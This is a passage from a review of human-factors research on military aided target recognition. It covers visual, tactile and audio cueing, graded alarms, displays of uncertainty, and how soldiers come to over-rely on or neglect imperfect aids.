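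Yeh and Wickens (2001), in *Display signaling in augmented reality*, then varied how often the cue was right. Sixteen military personnel flew a drone and searched for camouflaged targets, with cues that were 100 or 75 per cent reliable. Cues again helped them find expected targets and drew their attention away from unexpected ones, but both effects were smaller with the less reliable cues. This drop is the best reason to doubt that the accuracies in the arrow calculation would stay fixed. It also means tunnelling may get worse as algorithms improve, because people will have more reason to follow the cues.

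The drone experiment also compared two levels of realism in the terrain images. When the cues were reliable, people relied on them more with the more realistic images. Making a display more realistic may therefore change how much people rely on the aid, even if the aid stays the same.

There is also some evidence that incorrect cues are riskier on head-worn displays than on hand-held ones. Warden and colleagues describe an experiment in which soldiers received cues that were 85 per cent reliable, either on a hand-held display or as an arrow in a headset. The headset was more effective when the cue was right and caused more trouble when the cue marked a non-target. They attribute this to the 2001 experiment, but the reliability in its abstract is 75 per cent, and the abstract contains no mention of a hand-held display. The description better fits *Head up versus head down*, a 2003 study by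 Yeh, Merlo and colleagues.

### The Army laboratory's case for a softer mark

If a hard-edged box holds too much of a soldier's attention, a fainter mark might leave more for the rest of the scene. Larkin, Geuss and colleagues (2020) at the Army Research Laboratory argued for this approach in the *DSIAC Journal*, in seven recommendations on displays for rifle sights and headsets. They advise designers to highlight the target itself instead of drawing a box around the area that contains it. They say the highlight should change gradually, vary continuously with the threat, and show how certain the aid is, for example through its brightness or size. They consider yellow a reasonable colour to start with.

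The main concern is that the threat a person poses can change. A man may carry a rifle in the open, hide it under his coat and take it out again. If the display switches his marking from red to green and back, it may flicker, and each sudden change could pull the soldier's attention away from someone else. The soldier may also learn to ignore a person the aid first marked as harmless, and then respond slowly when that person draws a weapon. A glow that brightens gradually should reduce both problems.

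The recommendation to use yellow is more tentative. Soldiers could confuse red with the aiming mark in their sights and green with foliage, and colour-blind soldiers could confuse red with green. Yellow worked in two simulator experiments, but both took place indoors. Larkin and colleagues say it still needs testing in natural light and at different times of day.

The case for soft highlights came mostly from general research on attention. The most direct support was a 2017 study by Kneusel and Mozer, in which soft highlights helped people search images better than hard ones. The study used still images, but a soldier's view moves, so a headset has to redraw the highlight continually as the target walks and the soldier turns.

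The last two recommendations are to run trials with threats that change, and to include both targets the aid misses and harmless people it marks by mistake. A trial without uncued targets cannot detect tunnelling.

### A test with 40 soldiers

In *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality*, Gardony and colleagues (2022) tested the soft highlight in a moving scene. They analysed data from 40 male active-duty soldiers who guarded a checkpoint in virtual reality. In each trial, one armed figure walked towards the soldier from 50 or 100 metres away. The soldier had to decide from the camouflage pattern whether the figure was friendly, and then either shoot him or let him pass. Some patterns were clear, while others were a nearly even blend of the friendly and enemy designs.

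Each soldier did 24 trials with a yellow box, 24 with a yellow glow and 24 with no aid. The aid always marked the approaching figure, but it also marked three or four of the roughly ten civilians in view, so only one mark in four or five was on the right person. To test their awareness, the soldiers also had to report a civilian who appeared in one of four windows.

| Gardony and colleagues: averages | No aid | Box | Soft highlight |
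|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of the figure at the decision | 27.7 m | 25.0 m | 27.3 m |
| Frustration on the NASA-TLX | 36 | 38 | 45 |

The marks made almost no difference to performance. Neither mark led soldiers to look at the approaching figure sooner or identify him more accurately. With the box, they let him come about two and a half metres closer before deciding, a small but statistically reliable delay. They noticed the civilian in the window about as often and as quickly in all three conditions.

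Soldiers rated the soft highlight as more frustrating than having no aid. The other five NASA-TLX ratings did not differ, so an overall workload score could have hidden the problem. Several soldiers said the highlight made their eyes uncomfortable. The researchers had given it a grainy texture to imitate the limited resolution of current headsets, which may have made it flicker as the figure moved. The frustration may therefore be specific to this version of the highlight, but a designer who follows the 2020 advice on a similar headset could easily reproduce it. Soldiers with the highlight also spent more time looking at the surroundings and less at everything else.

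This experiment can't rule out that boxes cause tunnelling, because tunnelling should mainly affect things that people don't expect, and these soldiers expected the civilian. The civilian appeared in about 80 per cent of trials, always in one of the same four windows, and kept moving to attract attention. Watching the windows was a regular second job, and the soldiers reported 87.5 per cent of the civilians. They reported 72 per cent even of those they never looked at directly, so the figure was easy to see from the corner of the eye. The nuclear device in the earlier experiment was camouflaged and appeared in only one trial in ten.

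The marks may also have been too unhelpful to hold the soldiers' attention. The approaching figure came from one of only four places, and soldiers usually spotted him in under a second without any aid. They also had good reason to ignore the marks, since most were on civilians. That would fit the 2001 finding that tunnelling shrinks as cues become less reliable.

In half of the trials, the civilian appeared only while the soldier was looking at the approaching figure. This harder test of awareness produced the only hint of a problem. With the soft highlight, soldiers reported 81 per cent of these civilians, compared with 90 per cent of those who appeared at a set time. The difference is tentative, but the soft highlight was supposed to leave more attention for the surroundings. A better test would still wait until the soldier looks at the cued target, but would make the uncued threat rare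 and its location unpredictable.

### Losing one's place after a cue

Some aids move the sensor and mark the target. The Army's experimental gunnery system, the Advanced Targeting and Lethality Aided System (ATLAS), did this in soldier trials at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland in 2020. A reporter for Breaking Defense who tried it saw thermal video of the range on a touchscreen, with still pictures of possible targets down the left edge. When he tapped a picture, the turret swung its 50 mm cannon towards that target, and the system chose the ammunition. By then 44 soldiers had tried the system without firing live rounds.

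This design saves the gunner from having to turn or find the object, but it also takes away the view the gunner was searching. John Graybeal, an engineering psychologist at the Army's C5ISR Center, told The National Interest that soldiers using a virtual prototype could easily lose track of where they had been scanning after they tapped a picture and inspected the target. The gunner might then leave some of the ground unsearched or search the same ground twice.

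The developers solved this by having the sensor return to its previous position once the soldier had finished with the picture. The fix is cheap and easy to understand, and it came from letting soldiers use a prototype before the design was final. Graybeal gave no figures for how much time it saved or how many more targets soldiers found.

Returning the view doesn't recover the time spent away from it. If the gunner in the armoured vehicle example had such a system, checking boxes would interrupt the gunner's own scan for almost 17 minutes of every hour. The software would keep searching during that time, but it would miss anything it could not recognise. A wide-angle picture beside the close-up would let the gunner monitor the rest of the valley, but it would also add a second thing to look at.

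## Cueing by touch and sound

A visual cue such as a box, glow or arrow works only while the gunner is looking at the screen that shows it, and a gunner who also drives a robot spends much of the time looking at a different screen. A vibration on the body or a tone in the headset can reach the gunner even then, and it doesn't cover any of the picture. It also uses a sense that may be less busy than sight, so multiple-resource theory predicts that it will interfere less with the search for targets.

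Crews already need their hearing for conversation and radios, so it is not always free for cues. In Task & Purpose's *Army looks at vibrating seats and ‘3D sound’*, Heath Jones of the Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory discusses drivers who turn down the radio to see better. Drivers can easily turn down music, but they have to keep listening when they need spoken directions. Touch has fewer competing uses in a vehicle, which is why much of the Army's research has concerned vibrating belts.

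### What a vibration or a tone can carry

A vibrating belt indicates direction well. Eight vibrating elements spaced evenly around the waist divide the surroundings into 45-degree sectors. If the gunner's zoomed sight shows 15 degrees at a time, a vibration on the right hip leaves three views to check. Twelve elements would leave two, but the useful number is limited because closely spaced elements are harder to tell apart.

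The designer also has to decide what "front" means. In Chen and Terrence's tank simulator, a vibration above the navel meant the target was in the gunner's view, and the vibration moved around the waist as the turret turned. In an experiment on guiding robots, described below, the same spot meant north. On a helicopter belt, it meant straight ahead of the aircraft. Each choice suits its task, but a soldier who moves from one system to another could turn the wrong way.

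Sound can also indicate direction. 3-D audio software adjusts what each ear hears so that a tone seems to come from a particular place, though listeners often confuse sounds in front of them with sounds behind them. A simpler option is a voice that gives a clock position, such as "five o'clock".

Touch and sound can also convey urgency. Feltman, St. Onge and colleagues (2020), in *Pilot Cueing for 360° Obstacle Awareness During DVE Missions*, describe a system that warns helicopter pilots about obstacles when they can't see well. Its tones grow louder as an obstacle gets closer. As the danger increases, the system generally adds sound to the marks on a display, and then vibration, the most intrusive signal.

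A vibration doesn't show what the object is. It could be stronger when the aid is more confident, but the gunner might then mistake confidence for urgency. Two tanks in the same sector feel like one. Feltman and colleagues limited their tones to the two most urgent obstacles and the nearest power line, presumably because pilots could not tell many more apart. A gunner who is busy when a short vibration comes can't check it afterwards, so the aid needs to repeat it or put a mark on the screen.

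### A perfect aid and the civilians it ignored

Chen and Terrence's experiment with unreliable aids followed one in which the aid never made a mistake. According to *Effectiveness of Concurrent Performance of Military and Robotics Tasks*, 20 students did the tank gunner's job while controlling a robot and answering spoken questions. Each student completed six 15-minute runs. The robot drove itself in three of them, and the student drove it with a joystick in the other three. In each set of three, students had one run without cues, one with a vibrating belt, and one with the belt and a small diagram on the gunnery screen that showed the target's direction.

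As in the later experiment, each run had ten hostile soldiers and ten civilians, and the aid never cued the civilians. In this earlier experiment, however, it cued every hostile soldier and gave no false alarms.

The cues helped with nearly everything the researchers measured. With cues, students found significantly more of the hostile soldiers, over 84 per cent. They also found more targets with the robot when they were driving it, answered more of the spoken questions correctly, and rated their workload lower than the 70.5 out of 100 they reported without cues. On the robot task, the cues mainly helped students with low spatial ability, who caught up with the others.

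Detection of civilians fell from 45 to 28 per cent. In a typical run, students reported about three of the ten civilians instead of four or five.

This happened because the cues changed when the gunner needed to look. Without an aid, a hostile soldier could appear at any moment, so the gunner had to keep checking the gunnery screen and saw civilians there too. With a perfect aid, no vibration meant no hostile soldier, so the gunner could safely work on the robot until the belt vibrated, turn to the target, and then go back to the robot. Civilians who appeared between vibrations got less attention.

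The students were right to rely on the aid for hostile soldiers, so making it more accurate would not solve the problem and might make it worse, as with attentional tunnelling. Unlike with tunnelling, the cue here allowed the students to stop attending to the scene altogether.

Students found the fewest civilians with the belt alone, and significantly more when they also had the diagram, possibly because the diagram was on the gunnery screen, so anyone who checked it also glanced at the scene. A cue that gunners don't have to look at may therefore put them at a disadvantage when they have to watch for things the aid ignores.

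The experiment doesn't show that touch is better than sight, because the researchers left out a run with only the diagram. They expected it to work poorly in such a visual task. Much of the improvement may have come simply from knowing where the hostile soldiers were.

Afterwards, 65 per cent of the students said they had relied mostly or entirely on the belt and 15 per cent on the diagram. Those with better spatial ability tended to favour the belt more (correlation 0.53), perhaps because they find it easier to turn a sensation on the body into a direction. But every run with cues included the belt and only half included the diagram, so familiarity may explain some of the overall preference. When the aid was unreliable, the figures were much closer, at 41 per cent for the belt and 36 per cent for the diagram, and the correlation with spatial ability was almost the same.

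### Touch against sound

*The Effect of Audio and Tactile Cues on Soldier Decision Making* (Savick, Elliott and colleagues, 2008) compared the two kinds of cue with ten soldiers from Fort Knox. Each soldier played a tank game on one screen, scanning for enemies and shooting them. On a second screen, three robots followed marked routes and stopped at intervals to request the next direction. The soldier had to turn to that screen, see which robot had sent the request and send it a compass direction.

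The soldier always had a map of the routes. In one condition, the soldier worked out the direction from the map alone. In the others, the soldier also heard a voice that seemed to come from the correct direction or felt a vibration on that side of the waist.

| Savick and colleagues: averages | Map alone | Map and 3-D sound | Map and touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response time | 6.5 seconds | 6.6 seconds | 5.5 seconds |
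| Correct directions | 95% | 94% | 96% |
| Mental demand on the NASA-TLX | 5.2 | 6.6 | 3.8 |

Soldiers responded about a second faster with touch cues than with 3-D sound or the map alone, and the differences in accuracy could be due to chance. They rated touch as significantly less mentally demanding than 3-D sound, but neither rating differed reliably from the rating for the map alone.

The comparison between touch and the map is not quite fair, since the belt gave soldiers the correct direction and the map left them to work it out. But the 3-D sound also gave the direction, and it saved no time. Savick and colleagues suspect their audio software was the cause, because it used the same sound adjustments for everybody, and 3-D sound works best when tailored to each listener's hearing. The correct direction was never south, south-east or south-west, so soldiers should rarely have confused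 front with rear. A target behind the vehicle could be harder to locate by sound.

Glumm, Kehring and White (2006), in *Effects of Tactile, Visual, and Auditory Cues About Threat Location*, got a different result for touch. Soldiers shot at targets while following messages they would later have to recall. They had either no cues or perfect cues in one of four forms: a symbol on the screen, a spoken clock position, 3-D sound or vibration. With cues they hit 98 per cent of targets, compared with 64 per cent without them. They also fired sooner, remembered 23 per cent more of the messages and rated their workload 17 per cent lower.

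Soldiers took their first shot 13 per cent faster with the symbol or the spoken clock position than with touch, and 26 per cent faster than with 3-D sound. They also remembered about 10 per cent more of the messages with the symbol than with the other cues. These results give some reason to doubt the argument that designers should move cues off a busy screen.

In both experiments, 3-D sound was the weakest of the added cues. The results for touch differ, probably because the soldiers had different tasks. Savick's soldiers only had to choose one of a few compass directions, so a rough cue was enough. Glumm's soldiers had to find a target in the scene, and the symbol and the spoken clock position showed more exactly where to search.

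An earlier experiment by Glumm's group supports this explanation. Its targets were easier to see, and soldiers acquired them about a second faster with 3-D sound or a visual cue than with a spoken clock position. When the researchers made the targets less conspicuous in 2006, the spoken position became one of the two fastest cues. Someone who hears "five o'clock" needs a moment to turn the words into a direction, but the more precise cue can help them avoid a longer search afterwards.

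A designer might use a vibration to turn the gunner towards a camouflaged tank by a tree line, and a mark on the screen to show exactly where it is. The vibration alone may be enough for a large vehicle on open ground.

### One channel or two

Some of the largest reported benefits come from cueing more than one sense at once. In *Improving target detection in visual search through the augmenting multi sensory cues* (2013), 60 people searched for targets across several screens. With touch and sound cues together, they searched over 43 per cent faster than without cues, missed 86 per cent fewer targets and reported a workload more than 30 per cent lower. These figures compare two cues with none, so they don't show how much the second cue added to the first.

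Savick and colleagues cite a more direct comparison, in which platoon leaders took 63 per cent longer to respond to an alert on a visual display alone than to one accompanied by a sound or a vibration. A leader who is looking elsewhere can miss the visual alert but can still hear or feel the added signal. Glumm, Kehring and White tested visual cues for targets with and without a spoken direction, 3-D sound or touch. According to Savick and colleagues, adding 3-D sound and touch led to faster aiming and more hits.

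The most recent of these experiments gives a less clear result. In *Factors Affecting the Situational Awareness of Armored Vehicle Occupants*, Pei, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested 30 men in a simulated armoured vehicle. The visual cue was a small map showing the type and direction of each enemy vehicle, while the sound indicated only that an enemy had appeared. The researchers measured situation awareness by pausing the simulation to ask the men about the scene and by having them rate their own awareness.

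| Pei and colleagues: averages | Map | Sound | Map and sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on questions during the pause | 73 | 82 | 75 |
| Self-rated awareness | 19.2 | 21.4 | 18.7 |
| Shots that hit | 86% | 90% | 96% |
| Time to destroy the enemy | 18.5 seconds | 58.2 seconds | 23.1 seconds |
| Share of gaze on the map area | 12.8% | 1.1% | 4.7% |

Pei and colleagues conclude that two channels give higher situation awareness than one. Their shooting results and some of their eye measurements favour the combination, but both awareness scores were highest with sound alone. They report no significance test for these differences, so any of them could be due to chance.

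The 58-second result is weak evidence about sound cues in general, because this sound gave no direction and the men had to search the whole scene. That search may also explain their better awareness scores, which would fit Chen and Terrence's finding that people who had to keep looking for hostile soldiers also noticed more civilians. With both cues, the men looked at the map much less than with the map alone, perhaps because the sound signalled when to check it. They hit more often but took almost five seconds longer, so a designer who needs a fast first shot can't assume that the combination is better.

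### Three senses in a helicopter

Feltman and colleagues tested whether adding cues to a third sense would help pilots. Ten pilots flew a Black Hawk simulator through poor visibility along routes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Each pilot used five sets of cues, flying with each set once on a helmet display and once on a panel display. The basic set had ordinary flight symbols. The other four added visual marks for obstacles, either alone or with 3-D sound, a belt that gave touch cues for twelve directions, or both.

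On a workload scale from 1 to 10, pilots gave the basic set 5.3 and the combination of visual marks and sound 3.65. They rated workload significantly lower with all four sets that had obstacle cues than with the basic set, but the four did not differ reliably from one another. The pilots' ratings of their own situation awareness showed the same pattern. Adding touch to sight and sound brought no clear benefit, and the pilots liked sight and sound alone best. They also wanted to be able to reduce the number of audio alerts or turn them off.

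Flying performance did not clearly improve. Excluding landings, pilots spent 1.8 per cent of the time dangerously close to an obstacle when cues used sight, sound and touch, and 0.8 per cent when they used only sight and sound. Feltman and colleagues suggest that better awareness may have let pilots fly nearer to obstacles on purpose, but the figures would look the same if pilots were struggling to avoid them. Differences in difficulty between the routes also affected performance more than the cues did. With only ten pilots, the study could easily have missed a real benefit or harm.

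Avoiding a power line is also easier to cue than judging a target, which involves telling friend from foe. The pilot needs to know where the line is and how close, and sound and touch can convey both.

### Engines, armour and movement

Chen and Terrence set their belt's vibration about 20 decibels above the weakest a person could feel, or roughly ten times its amplitude. That margin is comfortable in a laboratory, but if a vehicle's shaking raised the weakest detectable vibration by 15 decibels, the signal would be less than twice the amplitude needed to feel it. Gunfire, engines and radio traffic can also drown out a tone. Savick and colleagues therefore recommend sending important cues through more than one sense, so that a soldier can still receive them despite noise or vibration.

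A tactile belt may still be useful in a vibrating vehicle. By 2007, Army researchers had tried tactile cues in a vibration simulator and a moving Humvee and reported faster decisions and better situation awareness.

The effects of body armour and movement are harder to judge from these experiments. The students wore their belts over a T-shirt and Savick's soldiers over an undershirt, and all of them sat indoors. The researchers fitted each belt to the wearer and placed its elements carefully. Under armour, a belt could slip as the soldier climbs out of a hatch, or a stiff plate could spread the vibration and make it hard to locate. If a belt rotated by one element, every cue would be 45 degrees off, and the wearer might not notice. A quick check would be to vibrate each element in turn once the soldier is wearing all the equipment, then again with the engine running.

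Recent reports mostly describe plans. After the fatal collision above the Potomac River in January 2025, Task & Purpose reported that the aeromedical laboratory would demonstrate touch and sound cues to drone operators at Fort Novosel in Alabama. Bethany Ranes, a scientist at the laboratory, said the technology was ready to deploy. But the laboratory had put off fitting it to its drone simulator until the Army had a firmer plan for its drone control stations.

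The laboratory bases its case for touch partly on helicopter accidents. Army investigators judged that a vibrating vest that warns pilots when the aircraft tilts could have prevented almost a quarter of 330 serious accidents between 1992 and 2011. That estimate was made in hindsight and concerns pilots who lost their sense of which way was up, so it offers little guidance on cueing targets. For drone operators, Jones said, researchers were still working out which information to move off the screen and which would be harmful to remove.

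## Showing how sure the machine is

A box, arrow or vibration usually looks or feels the same whether the object scored far above the aid's threshold or only just passed it. The aid has already computed that score, so a designer can show the operator some of that information. A graded alarm, also called a likelihood alarm, has two or more levels of cue, such as "possible target" for weaker evidence and "probable target" for stronger evidence. The operator can then examine the doubtful cues carefully and spend less time on the more certain ones.

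### How sorting saves time

In an invented example, an analyst receives 100 cues, 67 of which mark real targets. A full check takes a minute per cue, so checking them all takes 100 minutes. The same detector could label 60 of the cues "sure" and 40 "doubtful". The analyst then gives each sure cue a 15-second glance, which is too short to catch an error, and each doubtful cue the full minute.

| Label | Cues | Real targets if the scores are good | Real targets if the scores are poor |
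|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 60 | 57 | 40 |
| Doubtful | 40 | 10 | 27 |

The work takes 55 minutes with either good or poor scores, but three false cues slip through with good scores and 20 with poor ones. To avoid missing those 20, the analyst has to check everything fully, which takes 100 minutes again.

Scores are well calibrated if they match how often the aid is right, so that about 90 of every 100 cues scored 0.9 mark targets. Poor calibration isn't always this harmful. If every score were 0.1 too high but the cues were still in the right order, the unit could move the boundary between the labels and recover the saving. In the last column, about two-thirds of the cues under each label mark targets, so moving the boundary wouldn't help.

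The gunner in the armoured vehicle would save less time, because most of the 67 boxes are doubtful. If the scores follow bell curves, a stricter second threshold might label 16 boxes "sure", of which 12 would contain targets. Cutting the check on those 16 from 15 seconds to five would save less than three of the 17 minutes spent checking boxes each hour. When several boxes appear at once, the gunner might do better to check the sure ones first, since they contain two-thirds of the targets the aid has marked. But the other six are among the 51 doubtful boxes, which a busy gunner may never reach.

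### Mixed results since 1988

In 1988, Robert Sorkin, Barry Kantowitz and Susan Kantowitz tested graded alarms, called likelihood alarms, with only four people, who also had to do a tracking task. Grading the alarms didn't improve their tracking, but it helped them respond to the alarms when the tracking was difficult.

A larger experiment in 2014 shows more directly how people use the levels. In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, Wiczorek and Manzey had 60 people order chemicals for a simulated plant while an aid inspected containers for faults. Half had a plain alarm. The others had an alarm for strong evidence, which was right 88 per cent of the time, and a warning for weaker evidence. In each group, half the people could also look at the raw data before deciding.

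When people couldn't look at the data, they acted on about two-thirds of the plain alarms. With the graded aid, they acted on 99 per cent of the alarms and 31 per cent of the warnings, and made fewer wrong decisions. When they could look at the data, they checked 92 per cent of the plain alarms, while people with the graded aid checked 92 per cent of the warnings but only 37 per cent of the alarms. In that case, the number of wrong decisions was about the same for both aids. People with the graded aid completed more chemical orders whether or not they could look at the data.

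This supports the idea behind graded alarms, but the check was easy and always gave a definite answer, which a look at a blurred thermal image may not do. The plain alarm also used the lower of the graded aid's two thresholds. A plain alarm with a stricter threshold might have done just as well, since people ignored most of the warnings when they couldn't check them.

Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found no overall benefit from three alert levels over two. In their first experiment, 12 student pilots held a cursor on target while watching for aircraft on a collision course. The graded alert made them faster when the tracking was easy and slower when it was hard, whereas Sorkin's group had found a benefit when it was hard. The middle level marked aircraft that would pass three or four miles away, so pilots may have taken it as showing distance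 rather than uncertainty. In a dissertation covering four experiments, Colcombe also found that graded alerts didn't make up for the harm done by a lower threshold.

Experiments with target imagery have also had mixed results. In 2002 Mark St. John and Daniel Manes found that people searched images better when an aid graded the possible target locations instead of only marking them. But in a 2017 experiment by Fletcher and colleagues, cited in *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019), rings on a simulated sonar display showed how likely each return was to be a target, and they did not seem to help people tell targets from noise.

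In July 2026, Zhou reported in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* that a graded alarm could do harm. Graduate students searched X-ray images of bags for weapons with an aid that was 70, 80 or 90 per cent reliable. The aid gave either two messages, "danger" and "safe", or four, adding "warning" and "possible safe". At 70 and 80 per cent, the difference between the two versions could be due to chance. At 90 per cent, students with four messages had a sensitivity (*d′*) of 1.87, well below the aid's own 2.56, while students with two messages did slightly better than the aid.

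Zhou concludes that an accurate aid should give simple messages, because fine distinctions add little when it is nearly always right. But the aid's settings suggest that its finer labels were informative. In every 100 images, the 90 per cent aid should have made ten errors, six of them among the 16 images it labelled "warning" or "possible safe". Students could have corrected most of its mistakes by looking hard at those 16, but they failed to use the labels well. With only six students at each level of reliability, the result needs repeating before designers rely on it.

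The students' difficulty fits the earlier finding that people are inefficient at combining an aid's advice with their own judgement. In theory, a person with a *d′* of 2 and an independent aid with a *d′* of 3 could together reach √(2² + 3²), or about 3.6. If a coin toss settled every disagreement, they would reach only about 2.4, worse than the aid alone. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, found the same inefficiency in people who judged whether images of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange. Participants did about equally well whether or not the aid showed the strength of its evidence.

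### Why a score is not the chance that an object is hostile

The warm shape by the tree line scored 0.81, which a display could easily show as "81%". A commander would probably read that as an 81 per cent chance that the shape is an enemy tank, but the true chance could be a tenth of that or less.

Suppose the score is perfectly calibrated on test images, half of which contain tanks. Of the test objects that score 0.81, 81 per cent are tanks, which is odds of about 4.3 to 1. In the valley, only one object in 50 is a tank, so the starting odds are 1 to 49 instead of 1 to 1. The odds for the warm shape are therefore 4.3 to 49, a probability of about 8 per cent. If a quarter of the tanks in the valley are friendly, the chance that it is a hostile tank falls to 6 per cent. The software cannot determine from the image how many friendly tanks are nearby, so the crew needs the map and the radio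 for that.

Du and colleagues point out that people also confuse an aid's hit rate with its precision. They tested whether it matters which figure people get. Sixty students steered a simulated drone swarm and searched its photographs for a person, but could see only one of the two displays at a time. An aid announced "danger" when it detected someone. For the less reliable of the aid's two settings, one group learned that it found 87 per cent of threats and correctly stayed silent for 69 per cent of safe scenes. Another learned that 54 per cent of its alerts and 92 per cent of its silences were right. A third learned only that it was right 74 per cent of the time.

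All three descriptions of the aid were true, but students used it differently depending on which one they had been given. When the aid was silent, students who knew how often its silences were right left the photographs unchecked 84 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for those who knew only its overall accuracy and 38 per cent for those who knew its hit rate. The groups detected threats about equally well, but the hit-rate group steered worst because it spent more time checking photographs. A display should therefore show how often cues like the current one are right, and units need to update that figure when the base rate of targets changes. A crew that could die from one missed target may still have good reason to check when the aid is silent.

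A confidence score is also of little use when an object is unlike anything in the training images. Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024), in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, note that current algorithms do poorly in complex, changing scenes that no training set fully covers. They suggest that an aid could estimate the uncertainty that comes from gaps in its training and either withhold the label or show that uncertainty to the soldier.

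### A threat meter above the box

Gardony and colleagues tested the second option in virtual reality with 36 active-duty soldiers and analysed data from 29 of them. They reused the checkpoint task from the group's 2022 experiment, in which soldiers judge from the camouflage whether an approaching figure is friendly. This time the figure started 50 or 75 metres away.

Every approaching figure had a box around him. In one block of trials, the soldier saw only the box. In another, a bar above the box filled as the estimated threat rose from "100% friendly" to "100% enemy". In the third, a row of ten dots showed the same estimate, so that 75 per cent appeared as eight filled dots. The estimate changed ten times a second, and became more accurate and steadier as the figure approached. The movement was meant to convey uncertainty, an idea borrowed from hypothetical outcome plots, which show a series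 of possible results instead of one average.

Neither display made soldiers more accurate overall. The differences appeared only when the researchers looked separately at the figures with the clearest camouflage.

| Clearest camouflage: share of calls that were wrong | "Enemy" calls | "Friendly" calls |
|---|---|---|
| Near start, box alone | 10% | 34% |
| Near start, ten dots | 5% | 28% |
| Far start, box alone | 18% | 38% |
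| Far start, ten dots | 33% | 37% |

With the box alone, soldiers were cautious about calling someone an enemy, so those calls were wrong less often than "friendly" calls. Gardony and colleagues attribute this to military training to avoid shooting friendly troops. The caution disappeared for distant figures with both the bar and the dots. Gardony and colleagues conclude that soldiers trust their own eyes when they can see well and rely more on the display when they can't.

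That may be right, but it isn't clearly an improvement. With the dots, the caution seems to have disappeared because more "enemy" calls were wrong, and in combat such an error could kill a friendly soldier. The paper doesn't report a direct comparison of the 18 and 33 per cent, and both estimates are uncertain, so the increase may be chance.

Soldiers also saw the estimate when it was least accurate, because they decided after 3.3 seconds on average, when the figure had walked only a few metres. Points for performance and a small risk that the figure would shoot encouraged them to decide quickly. A programming error delayed the far figures by about a second, so the researchers couldn't analyse whether either display made soldiers faster. A designer might leave the meter off until the estimate is accurate enough to be useful. Showing threat and uncertainty separately might also help, since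 a half-full bar could mean "no idea" or "moderately dangerous".

### Number, colour, blur or words

Each way of showing uncertainty can mislead the operator. Some misreadings are well documented, while others, such as those for colour and blur, are risks a designer should test for.

| Display | Advantage | Possible misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | Exact and compact | The operator takes a hit rate or raw score for the chance that the object is hostile |
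| Frequency, such as eight dots in ten | Easy to count | The operator doesn't know what the ten stand for |
| Colour | Quick to see | Red suggests "enemy" when it means "certain" |
| Blur or fading | Suggests doubt without explanation | A doubtful target looks unimportant, or the operator misses the mark |
| Word, such as "possible" | Needs no arithmetic | Two operators understand different probabilities |

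Gardony and colleagues cite a 2012 study in which people rated fuzziness the most intuitive sign of uncertainty, ahead of location, colour value, arrangement, size and transparency. But a fuzzy or transparent box is harder to see, and the doubtful objects may be the ones the operator most needs to look at. Frequencies are generally easier to understand than percentages, especially for people who are less comfortable with numbers. Even experts often misread error bars, the lines that show a range around an estimate.

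People may understand a display better without making better decisions. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, Bartlett and McCarley (2019) repeated their coloured-dot task with the aid's evidence shown as a raw value, a likelihood ratio, a confidence rating, a verbal expression, or words combined with a spatial display. People did about equally well with every format, and fell far short of the ideal with all of them. Neyedli and colleagues (2011) did find that format mattered in a combat identification task. People told friend from foe better when the aid's reliability appeared as a random mesh rather than a pie chart, and when it was part of the main display rather than separate.

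An aid's reputation also affects how people interpret its stated confidence. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss gave 41 people advice from an aid during a target detection task. When the aid was highly confident, people followed its advice more readily if it was described as an "expert" than as a "novice". A manufacturer's description could therefore change how much weight a crew gives to a confidence rating of 75%.

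### Learning how often the aid is right

Operators also form their own view of an aid from experience. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, reanalysed three experiments in which 240 students classified vessels with an aid. After each vessel, students saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the aid's next answer would be right. The aid's reliability often changed without warning, and for one group it switched between 95 and 55 per cent every 40 vessels.

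On average, the students' estimates followed these changes but lagged behind and never fully caught up. They also depended heavily on whether the aid's latest answer had been right. The model that best described most groups starts from a simple rule:

new estimate = old estimate + *α* × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong, and *α* is the learning rate. In the model, a person keeps a slow and a fast estimate and uses the slow one unless the two differ by more than a set limit. For the group that started at 95 per cent, the average learning rate was 0.03 for the slow estimate and 0.35 for the fast one, and the average limit was 0.30.

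If a person with these values believes the aid is right 90 per cent of the time, one error lowers the estimate only to 87 per cent. After a second error in a row, the person switches to the fast estimate, which is 38 per cent. One correct answer then brings the estimate back to 85 per cent. An operator could overreact to a short run of chance errors and still be slow to notice a lasting change. If the aid's reliability fell permanently from 90 to 50 per cent, the slow estimate would take about 23 outcomes to fall halfway, to 70 per cent. At 67 boxes an hour, that is about 20 minutes, even if the gunner learned whether each box was correct.

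People can easily miss small changes in an aid's reliability. In one experiment, researchers told students that the aid had been 90 per cent reliable in the past, then lowered its reliability for 40 vessels. Among students whose results clearly favoured one model, a model with no learning best described 47 per cent when reliability fell to 70 per cent, but only 4 per cent when it fell to 30 per cent. Some of the students who didn't learn may not have been trying.

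These students had only one task and always learned the correct answer. Strickland and colleagues suggest that busy operators may stop keeping track and fall back on their earlier opinion of the aid, but they did not test this. A gunner also gets less feedback. Checking a box can reveal a false alarm, but the gunner will not learn of a miss unless the target turns up some other way. A gunner who stops checking the "sure" boxes will not find out if they become less accurate, and one who ignores the "doubtful" boxes will not learn how many marked real targets. A unit could partly make up for this by reviewing a sample of marked and unmarked objects with the crew after a mission, and by warning crews when a change of terrain or weather has made the aid less accurate.

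## Finding and reducing over-reliance and neglect of the aid

A gunner who trusts the aid too much stops checking its cues, and one who trusts it too little ignores good cues. Either mistake can get the crew killed or lead them to kill someone they should not have fired on. Correcting one can worsen the other, so a unit has to find out which problem it has before retraining anyone.

### How complacency and automation bias overlap

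Research on complacency began with people who monitor machines such as autopilots, and research on automation bias began with people who receive advice from a computer. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed both and concluded that the two problems overlap because both depend on where people direct their attention. For example, a gunner who stops scanning the left flank isn't looking at the evidence there, and a commander who accepts the label "tank" for a tractor may not have looked at the evidence either.

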